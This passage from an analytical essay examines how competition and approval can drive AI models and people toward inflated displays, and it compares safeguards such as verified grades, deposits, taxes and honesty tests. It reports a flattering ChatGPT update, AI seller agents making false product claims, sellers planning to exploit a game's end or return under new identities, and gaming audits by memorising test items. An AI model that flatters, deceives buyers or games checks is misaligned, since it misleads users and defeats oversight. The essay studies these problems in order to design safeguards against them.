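Users therefore favored the flattering version twice, first in their ratings during training and again in the trial. Unlike the agents in Tang and colleagues' tool markets, this model had its weights changed, and it harmed the people it flattered. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

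Before withdrawing the update, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, and it says this reduced much of the harm. That is only weak evidence that the model didn't value what it was doing, as with the Gemini sellers that exaggerated less when asked to be accurate.

OpenAI could replace the flattering model for everyone within about a day, which would be impossible in a market where thousands of owners run their own agents. The correction also depended on the flattery being obvious, since a milder version could have passed the same tests, pleased the same users and stayed in place.

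### Cover letters after ChatGPT

Competition for jobs has produced a different result. Cover letters became more impressive but lost much of their value as signals. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied about 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short contracts. A language model scored a large share of the cover letters from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely each letter addressed the specific job.

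| | Before ChatGPT (January 2021 to November 2022) | After (March to July 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Cut in asking price that would help an applicant as much as one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |

Scores also varied more in the later period, so one standard deviation covered more points. The effect of one extra point on an applicant's chances fell by almost two thirds.

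Before ChatGPT, applicants spent only a minute and a half on average reading the job post and writing the letter, but those who spent longer wrote more tailored letters and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The letter therefore signaled how well an applicant was likely to do the job, much as schooling signals ability in Spence's model.

In April 2023, the site gave some paying members a button that wrote the letter for them. Letters written this way scored 11.88 on average, and those that took applicants longer tended to score lower. In the later period, tailoring no longer predicted a five-star result.

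Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, compared workers with and without access to an AI cover-letter tool. Access made workers' letters more tailored and may have raised their chance of hearing from an employer by about 5%, although that estimate is fragile. Across the market, the correlation between tailoring and hearing from an employer fell by 52%, while the correlation between an applicant's reputation on the site and hearing from an employer rose by 22%. Experienced employers discounted tailored letters more than inexperienced ones. The economist Judd Kessler told Fortune (2026) that employers had "stopped relying on cover letters". That overstates the result for first contacts but fits the result for job offers, whose correlation with tailoring fell below zero.

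Employers valued tailored letters less as the letters improved, which is the opposite of a runaway process. This was probably because they had valued the letters only as a way to find good programmers, and they bore the consequences when a letter misled them.

Some of the change may have other causes. AI may have altered which jobs employers posted, and GPT-4 came out a month before the button did. Both studies also use data from the same site, so they confirm each other less strongly than studies of two separate markets would.

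It is also unclear how much harm followed. Using a simulation based on the earlier period, Galdin and Silbert estimate that without informative letters, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, completed jobs or wages after the button arrived. They warn that newcomers could suffer when employers rely more on reputation, which newcomers don't have yet.

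In Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI hides differences in skill under some conditions and reveals them more sharply under others. There is a hint of the second effect in the Freelancer.com data, where applicants who used the AI drafting button were more likely to get an offer if they spent longer editing the draft. Longer editing wasn't associated with higher tailoring scores, so employers may have been responding to something those scores don't measure.

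### Votes on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote there, and votes add to an agent's public score, called karma. If agents learned to seek one another's approval, their posts should come to resemble posts that had won votes.

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether votes influence what agents post. They divided each agent's history into groups of ten posts and checked whether the next ten were closer in meaning or wording to the agent's most popular recent posts than to its least popular ones. On average they were not, and the results looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on another agent's post didn't make an agent's later posts more like that post either.

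Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, reached the opposite conclusion. They compared agents' posts with the agents' self-descriptions. Of 9,214 agents, 71% wrote posts that matched their self-descriptions less well after their most popular post. They interpret this as drift caused by social reward.

This comparison had no shuffled votes or similar baseline, and there are other reasons to expect such a change. Agents' posts and comments moved away from their descriptions during their first week anyway. Also, 57% of all posts in the data were computer-readable messages for creating a digital token, and about 356,000 of these appeared on a single day, February 9. An agent that started posting these messages after its most popular post would seem to have drifted even if the votes had no effect.

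Feng and colleagues also report that agents posted more after a popular post. Among the agents with the most karma, about 60% of posts came after the agent's most popular one, compared with about 35% among agents with less karma. By chance alone, the share would be near half for an agent with many posts and a third for an agent with three. The evidence that votes changed what agents wrote is therefore weak, and Li, Li and Zhou's null result is more convincing because of its baseline.

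People were also behind much of the activity. A security failure revealed that about 17,000 human accounts ran the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that a person could post as any of them. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents acted on their own. The software behind many of these agents activates them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person stepped in. Of 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 15.3% posted regularly, 54.8% posted irregularly, and the rest fell in between. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments. None of six widely reported episodes, which included agents founding a religion, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

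Irregular timing is an imperfect sign of human involvement, because technical problems can also cause it. Promotional wording and the type of owner, two other possible signs, had no clear relation to timing. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but the leaked accounts and the four busy commenters are enough to rule out treating Moltbook as a society of independent agents.

*Form Without Function* (2026) separates Moltbook's influence on agents from that of their underlying models. Posting volume and upvote rates changed when the site changed its instructions to agents, but a flattering tone and a uniform vocabulary persisted. The paper attributes those two traits to the models. If that is right, the agents learned to flatter in training rather than from votes on Moltbook.

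Approval on Moltbook also had few consequences. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes agents whose main jobs are elsewhere, such as writing code or assisting their owners. An owner has little reason to copy an agent for its high karma or to delete one because other agents ignore it. Moltbook therefore lacked the copying required for drift through a population, and its results can't show what would happen in a market where unpopular agents disappear.

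### Writing for AI buyers

An agent's popularity matters more when AI systems choose what people read or buy. Web publishers already adapt their pages to get picked by AI search tools, a practice called generative engine optimization. Tang and colleagues cite experiments by Faghih and colleagues in which assertive or promotional wording in a tool's description multiplied how often AI agents used it, even when competing tools worked identically. Sellers therefore have an incentive to use such wording, but researchers wrote the descriptions in these experiments, so the results don't measure how often real sellers do so.

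The descriptions real vendors had posted in the Apify store before Tang and colleagues' experiment overclaimed far less than the Gemini sellers later did, though the sample is small. The vendors may have been writing mainly for human customers, who could also see prices and would stop paying for a tool that didn't work. A better test would follow the same listings for several years as AI agents make a growing share of purchases, and run each tool regularly to see whether its description has become less accurate.

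### Audiences and companies

Audiences rarely decide alone which models survive. OpenAI chose to train on users' ratings, release the update and then withdraw it, and Meta chose which of its 27 versions to publish. Boudry and Friederich would compare both companies to dog breeders. A company may keep a version because users like it, because it is cheaper to run or because it is safer, and the public never sees most of the rejected versions. If released models become more charming over the years, audiences may have selected for charm, developers may have wanted it for their own reasons, or it may have been a side effect of some other improvement.

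Records of the rejected versions could help separate these explanations. For each version, researchers would need its score with voters and the company's own results for accuracy, safety and running costs. If voters' scores predicted which version a company released, even among versions that did equally well on everything else, voters would be influencing the selection. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish the score of every version permanently, but the companies would still have to supply their own results.

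## What has been shown to hold signaling in check

Employers on Freelancer.com, who paid for bad hires themselves, gave tailored cover letters less weight without any regulator telling them to. Where those making the choice don't notice the damage or don't bear it, signaling will keep growing unless something else slows it.

The runaway model offers a way to compare these mechanisms. In its simplified form, a runaway requires

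aB > cG + Hk

Here, a is how strongly a taste rewards display, and B is how closely taste and display are linked. The penalty for enlarging a display rises at rate c, and k is the strength of selection against choosing by display. G measures how much agents differ in display, and H how much they differ in taste. Some mechanisms change these terms, while others only shrink displays or delay escalation.

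### Proof of quality

Suppose three sellers have products worth 90, 60 and 30, and a buyer pays what she expects a product to be worth. If she can't tell them apart, she pays 60 for each. If sellers can prove their quality for free, the one with the best product does. The buyer then knows that the other two products are worth 45 on average, so the seller whose product is worth 60 gains by proving its quality too. Only the seller of the worst product stays silent, and the buyer can infer that it is worth 30. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument, known as unraveling, in 1981. It implies that buyers can get good information without a law requiring disclosure.

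The argument holds only if proof is cheap and buyers are skeptical. If proof costs 20, the best seller still discloses and keeps 70, but the middle seller stays silent because that earns 45 instead of 40. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (2026) models buyers who treat ungraded goods as average. If half of all goods are good and a good one is worth 100, an honest seller prefers a certificate to no grade only if the certificate costs less than 50. If nine in ten are good, the limit falls to 10, so certificates may disappear from a mostly honest market.

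Proof of quality lowers *a* when buyers use it in place of the display. It may also raise *k*, because buyers who keep following displays do worse than those who check the proof. It does neither when buyers like the display for its own sake, and the auditing that Bostrom imagined has the same limit.

### Restaurant grades

The best-known test of disclosure began in Los Angeles County in November 1997, when a television station aired hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. Within two months, an ordinance required restaurants to post their hygiene grades in the window, though the county's cities could decide whether to adopt it.

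Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that hygiene grade cards raised restaurants' inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant's revenue didn't respond to its score before the cards were introduced, but afterwards an A brought in 5% more than a B. Scores improved almost as much where posting was voluntary, as unraveling predicts, though owners may have expected it to become compulsory. Jin and Leslie also found 20% fewer hospitalizations for foodborne illness, which is evidence that hygiene improved, since more generous inspectors could have raised the scores without any change in hygiene.

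The result for illness has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reproduced it and extended the hospital data from five years to 26. Southern California had suffered one of the state's largest salmonella outbreaks shortly before grading began, and cases were already falling. The original method gave the same apparent effect in southern counties that had not changed their grading.

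Jin and Leslie (2019) replied, in an article of the same title, that hospitalizations in Los Angeles did fall relative to central and northern California. They conceded that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of southern California, and suggested that the county's rules might have improved nearby restaurants too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, disputed that explanation.

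New York City later adopted grades too. According to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018), the city's rate of *Salmonella* infections then fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. As in the Los Angeles comparison, some other change in the city may explain the fall.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so we still have reasonable evidence that customers used the grades and that restaurants pursued them, but much weaker evidence that the food became safer. A grade is itself a signal, and it helps customers only if it still reflects hygiene. The Transparency Policy Project describes signs that inspectors became more lenient over time, as well as grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

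### Records of what a tool does

AI buyers often lack even a simple posted quality grade. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) notes that a model picks a tool by its name, its accepted inputs and its description. The tool's own server supplies all three, and the model can't inspect the code.

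Tang and colleagues propose that platforms, which can observe tools as they run, show buyers the fields each tool returns alongside the seller's description. Such records could help most where sellers inflate their descriptions as much as the Gemini sellers did. But they didn't test the proposal, and no published experiment seems to have shown such records to AI buyers while sellers adapted to them.

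The closest test, *LLM eBay* (2026), simulates a marketplace for fine-tuned models in which the platform checks whether each model writes in the style its seller reports. Checking reduced misreporting by 96.5%, and the market achieved 96% of the benefit possible with perfect information. When an attacker fully controlled the checker, the market achieved 69% of that benefit. The platform checked only style, which is easier to measure than usefulness or safety.

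Records also give sellers something new to optimize. When sellers do so, the record becomes a new display, with its own a and B. Suppose a platform tests every scraper each week on the same thirty products. A vendor could store the right answers for those thirty, get a perfect record and return nothing for any other product. Volkswagen did something similar when it gave diesel cars software that recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Keeping the test products secret and changing them would make this harder, but sellers could still neglect whatever the platform doesn't measure. Leslie raised this risk about grading health plans in an article by Stanford GSB (2005).

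Buyers could also pay for outside evidence, though this is still only a proposal. *Paying to Know* (2026) describes a market in which AI buyers purchase test results from laboratories and opinions from reviewers, who lose standing and income if outcomes contradict them.

### Complaints and deposits

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule for platforms that can't check sellers' claims but do receive complaints. The tests used simulated markets of 30 AI merchants with real product catalogs. The rule lowers a seller's rating only for complaints beyond the level that honest sellers get by mistake. The penalty is heavier for highly rated sellers, because buyers scrutinize them less. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% of them under a strong penalty for every complaint.

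The tolerance leaves room for some lying. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, 55% of misled buyers complain, and the platform tolerates complaints from 7.5% of buyers. A seller can then mislead one buyer in twenty without penalty. If only 10% of misled buyers complain, the seller can mislead half its buyers. Complaints would therefore be a poor safeguard where AI buyers don't notice that they chose badly.

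The penalty by itself barely changed what the merchants wrote, and protected buyers mainly by reducing liars' sales. Merchants became more honest only when they also received a note after each drop in their rating, telling them to reconsider what might have caused the drop. With a version of the note that stayed in memory, the share of added claims that were false fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. Yang and colleagues call this self-interested honesty. But no group received the same note without a penalty, so the note's wording may explain much of the improvement. A formula generated the complaints, and all four models are older than those in Tang and colleagues' markets.

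Deposits deter lying even if the platform never detects a lie, because buyers have a reason to challenge it. In the market that Lei and colleagues simulated, a deceived buyer could pay $1 to challenge a false claim and win the seller's $8 deposit. An honest high-quality sale earned the seller $4, while a false claim earned $6 if nobody challenged it and lost $2 if somebody did. Lying therefore earned less on average than honesty once buyers challenged more than a quarter of false claims.

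Besides reducing false claims, deposits raised average seller profit per run from 1,234 to 1,625 and nearly doubled buyers' gains. With deposits, sellers who heard alarming news about fees or debts falsely advertised at most one good per run on average. After news of a price war, however, they falsely advertised an average of 8.0 goods per run with deposits and 9.8 without. The platform fixed all prices, so the news changed sellers' beliefs about competition but not how much they could earn.

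Sellers can escape a bad rating more easily than the loss of a deposit, because a seller that disappears still forfeits its deposit. When Lei and colleagues asked sellers in the ratings-only market about their plans, every seller intended to exploit the end of the game, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it. About 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) notes that easily created identities, fake feedback and model updates all weaken a seller's record.

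### Taxes that rise with display

Frank proposes a progressive consumption tax to curb people's wasteful spending. Households would pay tax on their income minus their savings and a generous allowance, at rates that rise with spending. Suppose two neighbors each plan a $100,000 kitchen to keep up with the other, and the tax doubles the price. If both keep to their budgets, each gets a $50,000 kitchen, neither falls behind, and the government collects $100,000 from the two of them.

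The runaway model shows why it matters that the rates rise. A flat charge s on each unit of display changes net selection to

u = ay − cz − s

A large enough s makes u negative, so displays shrink at first. But s doesn't move the tipping point, because u still grows or shrinks at the rate (aB − cG)/2, which doesn't contain s. If tastes later strengthen enough to make u positive again, the runaway resumes. A charge that rises with the size of the display does move the tipping point, because it adds to c.

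In the earlier example with B = 0.7, raising c from 0.2 to 0.3 prevents a runaway, but displays still grow to 20 units. Raising c to 0.5 stops them at 1.8 units. A tax could therefore end a runaway and still leave a lot of waste.

Nobody has tested Frank's tax as a way to reduce display. India and Ceylon introduced versions of an expenditure tax in the 1950s, on the advice of the economist Nicholas Kaldor, and soon abandoned them. People could avoid such a tax by disguising consumption as business spending or by competing in ways that don't involve money. A tax on AI agents would need something measurable to apply to, such as advertising or computing power, but a boast that costs a fraction of a cent to write leaves almost nothing to tax. Penalties for false claims are a better way to raise c for such boasts.

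### Bans on particular displays

Governments have more often banned specific displays. Sumptuary laws, common in medieval and early modern Europe, limited what people of each rank could wear or eat. Elizabethan England reserved purple silk and cloth of gold for the highest ranks. Michel de Montaigne objected in the sixteenth century that allowing only princes to wear velvet and gold braid would make everyone else want them more. In Japan, merchants under similar rules wore plain robes with expensive linings. The linings show how a ban can move display elsewhere, though this is historical evidence and not a measured effect. Bank customers studied by Bursztyn and colleagues behaved similarly when they sought a more exclusive card.

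In July 2021, China banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in core school subjects during the nine years of compulsory education. It also banned such classes on weekends and holidays. The education ministry said in early 2022 that more than 90% of in-person tutoring businesses in these subjects had gone. But tutoring also moved into private homes, and within months of the ban the ministry ordered a crackdown on secret lessons, including those given by tutors employed as domestic staff.

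Business closures don't show how much families spent on tutoring. The ban left competitive exams in place, so the prize was as valuable as before. In the earlier model of a contest for a fixed prize, total spending doesn't depend on the price of tutoring. If secrecy doubles the price, families buy half as many hours and spend the same amount. Children gain some free time, but the poorest families may drop out of the contest. South Korea banned private tutoring in 1980, but wealthy families hired tutors in secret, and the country's constitutional court struck down the ban in 2000.

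A ban that people obey reduces G and B for the forbidden display, because everyone's display ends up at the same limit. People still want to be ahead of others. Neither ban reduced the stakes, though adding places at good schools would.

Similar limits could apply to human enhancement. A government could forbid clinics from reporting embryos' scores for height or intelligence while allowing tests for serious disease. Nobody has shown how well this would work, and parents could send the genetic data to a company abroad.

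### Drug testing

Sport can enforce a ban better than most of society because its governing bodies can exclude cheats from the contest. In the earlier example of two runners, a single test deterred doping only if the penalty was worth almost nine prizes. If a runner faces ten independent tests, her chance of getting caught rises from about 1% to 11%, and a penalty worth slightly less than one prize is enough. In practice, repeated testing helps less than this, because an athlete who knows how to hide a drug from one test can probably hide it from the next.

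Laboratories can also store samples and retest them years later with better methods. The International Olympic Committee caught many athletes from the 2008 and 2012 Games this way. Retesting comes too late for a clean rival to stand on the podium at the Games, but it makes it risky to rely on a drug that nobody can detect yet.

The testers themselves may cheat. According to Richard McLaren's 2016 investigation for the World Anti-Doping Agency, Russian officials at the Sochi Winter Olympics passed tainted samples through a hole in the laboratory wall and swapped them for clean ones. This resembles the attack in *LLM eBay*, where control of the verifier undid much of the benefit. Testing adds to c only if the penalty grows with the amount of doping. A fixed penalty for any doping works like the flat charge s.

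### Making sellers honest

An instruction to be accurate is the easiest safeguard to add, and one sentence was enough to restrain the Gemini sellers in Tang and colleagues' market. Yang and colleagues tried six wordings, from a polite request to a checklist, with less success. When they told merchants to win at all costs, between 43% and 93% of added claims were false with the instruction, compared with 82% to 99% without it. The most effective wording described the penalty for lying, but it helped with only two of the four models.

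The older models and the stronger pressure to win may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues also counted a claim as false if the product's catalog record didn't support it, so gaps in a record could inflate the measured rates. But Ying and colleagues also found many falsehoods from bidders that were advised to be honest, so instructions alone are unreliable.

Such instructions also protect a market only if nearly every seller uses them. If 10% of sellers omit the instruction and gain 20% more copies per round than the rest by exaggerating, they make up 81% of the market after 20 rounds. The instruction lowers the displays of sellers that obey it but doesn't change the tipping point.

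Testing models before release could keep out the worst exaggerators. Tang and colleagues suggest giving a model accurate information about a product, an incentive to overstate it, and instructions that leave open whether to be honest. The score is the number of claims that the model's own information contradicts. A short test might be enough. In every market that went badly, it took at most three rewrites for unsupported claims to rise above the highest level in the other markets, and this happened no later than the first fall in buyers' success. At the average cost in that study, three rewrites by ten sellers would require about $1.50 of computing for the sellers, plus the cost of the buyers.

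In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) argue more generally for testing models as competitors. They let ten simulated users choose among up to seven models and learn from whether the answers were correct. Llama 3.3 ended with about 5% of the questions, although a share proportional to its accuracy would have been 13%. Scores from isolated tests can therefore be a poor guide to market share. The experiment scored only correctness, so it can't show whether competition would reveal dishonesty that other tests miss.

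Developers could also train models to be honest toward third parties, meaning people and agents other than the model's own user. Liu and colleagues' honesty training covered only lies to the person in the conversation. No published experiment seems to have trained sellers to be honest toward rival users' agents and then put them in a competitive market. Kutasov and colleagues' results on Claude suggest that such training should teach the reasons for honesty as well as give examples of it. If the training worked, models would differ less in how much they exaggerate, so selection would have less to act on, though a single company that skipped the training could bring that variation back.

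### Changing who chooses and who gets copied

If people must approve every copy of an agent, they can refuse to copy agents that make empty displays. This adds to c for displays that people notice and dislike, but if people enjoy a display, their approval adds to a. OpenAI's flattering update illustrates both effects. Users' approval helped the flattery reach release, and the company's control over copying let it remove the model within days. This is only one case, and nobody has compared markets with and without human approval.

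Choosers could also come from different model families than sellers. In the earlier closed loop, the share of agents that wrote and preferred ornate listings reached 94% after 24 rounds. If half of the buyers instead come from an outside family with no preference about style, the ornate share follows

p + 0.3p²(1 − p)

and reaches only 24% after 24 rounds. The mixture halves the effect of B but doesn't remove it, so ornate agents still take over eventually. If the outside buyers choose plain listings 80% of the time, the ornate share falls from the start. This works only if the families' tastes really differ, and Laurito and colleagues found that models from several companies shared a preference for AI-written descriptions.

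Developers can apply the same idea to training by keeping judges separate from producers. If a developer trains a writer on the choices of a fixed judge, changes in the writer can't change the judge's preferences, so B is zero. The writing will still move toward whatever the judge favors, even when the judge is wrong. The developer could occasionally replace the judge with one trained on separate human judgments. No published experiment seems to have compared fixed, separate and shared judges over many generations of display.

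Slower copying reduces the changes in display and taste by the same factor, so it delays a runaway in a population above the tipping point but doesn't prevent it. If sellers copy one another once a month instead of once a day, thirty rounds take two and a half years instead of a month, which gives people time to notice.

Slower copying can change the outcome when information about harm arrives late. Suppose a boastful listing is copied 20% more than others each round, and buyers' complaints take ten days to appear. With daily copying, boastful sellers multiply sixfold relative to the others before the first complaint. If copying happens every two weeks, complaints can count against the boast before anyone copies it, so c and k take effect in time. This too is an untested inference from the model. Embryo selection is already slow, but its harms may take just as long to appear.

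### The mechanisms compared

None of these mechanisms has had a long test in a population whose tastes could change along with its displays.

| Mechanism | Evidence | Main way of failing | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified quality | Restaurant grades affected scores and revenue; the effect on illness is disputed. Untested for tool records beside AI sellers' claims | Sellers optimize the audit, or graders become lenient | Both |
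| Complaint penalties and deposits | Helped in simulations with older models | Buyers don't notice harm; sellers return under new names | AI agents |
| Progressive consumption tax | Untested against display | People disguise spending or compete in other ways | Mainly enhanced humans |
| Bans on particular displays | Historical cases; China's legal tutoring businesses shrank, but the effect on spending is unclear | Secret markets and substitute displays | Enhanced humans |
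| Drug testing | Catches some athletes but probably misses most dopers | Undetectable drugs or corrupt testers | Enhanced humans |
| Instructions to be accurate | Worked for one current model, but often failed with older ones | Sellers leave them out or ignore them | AI agents |
| Honesty tests before release | Reveal large differences between models; effect on markets untested | Models do well only on the test | AI agents |
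| Training for honesty toward third parties | Untested in competitive markets | Honesty stays limited to familiar situations | AI agents |
| Human control over copying | One quick withdrawal of a flattering model; no controlled test | People like the display | AI agents |
| Choosers from different model families | Untested | The families share tastes | AI agents |
| Judges kept apart from producers | Untested over many generations | Producers exploit a fixed judge's mistakes | AI agents |
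| Slower copying | Untested | Nobody uses the extra time | AI agents |
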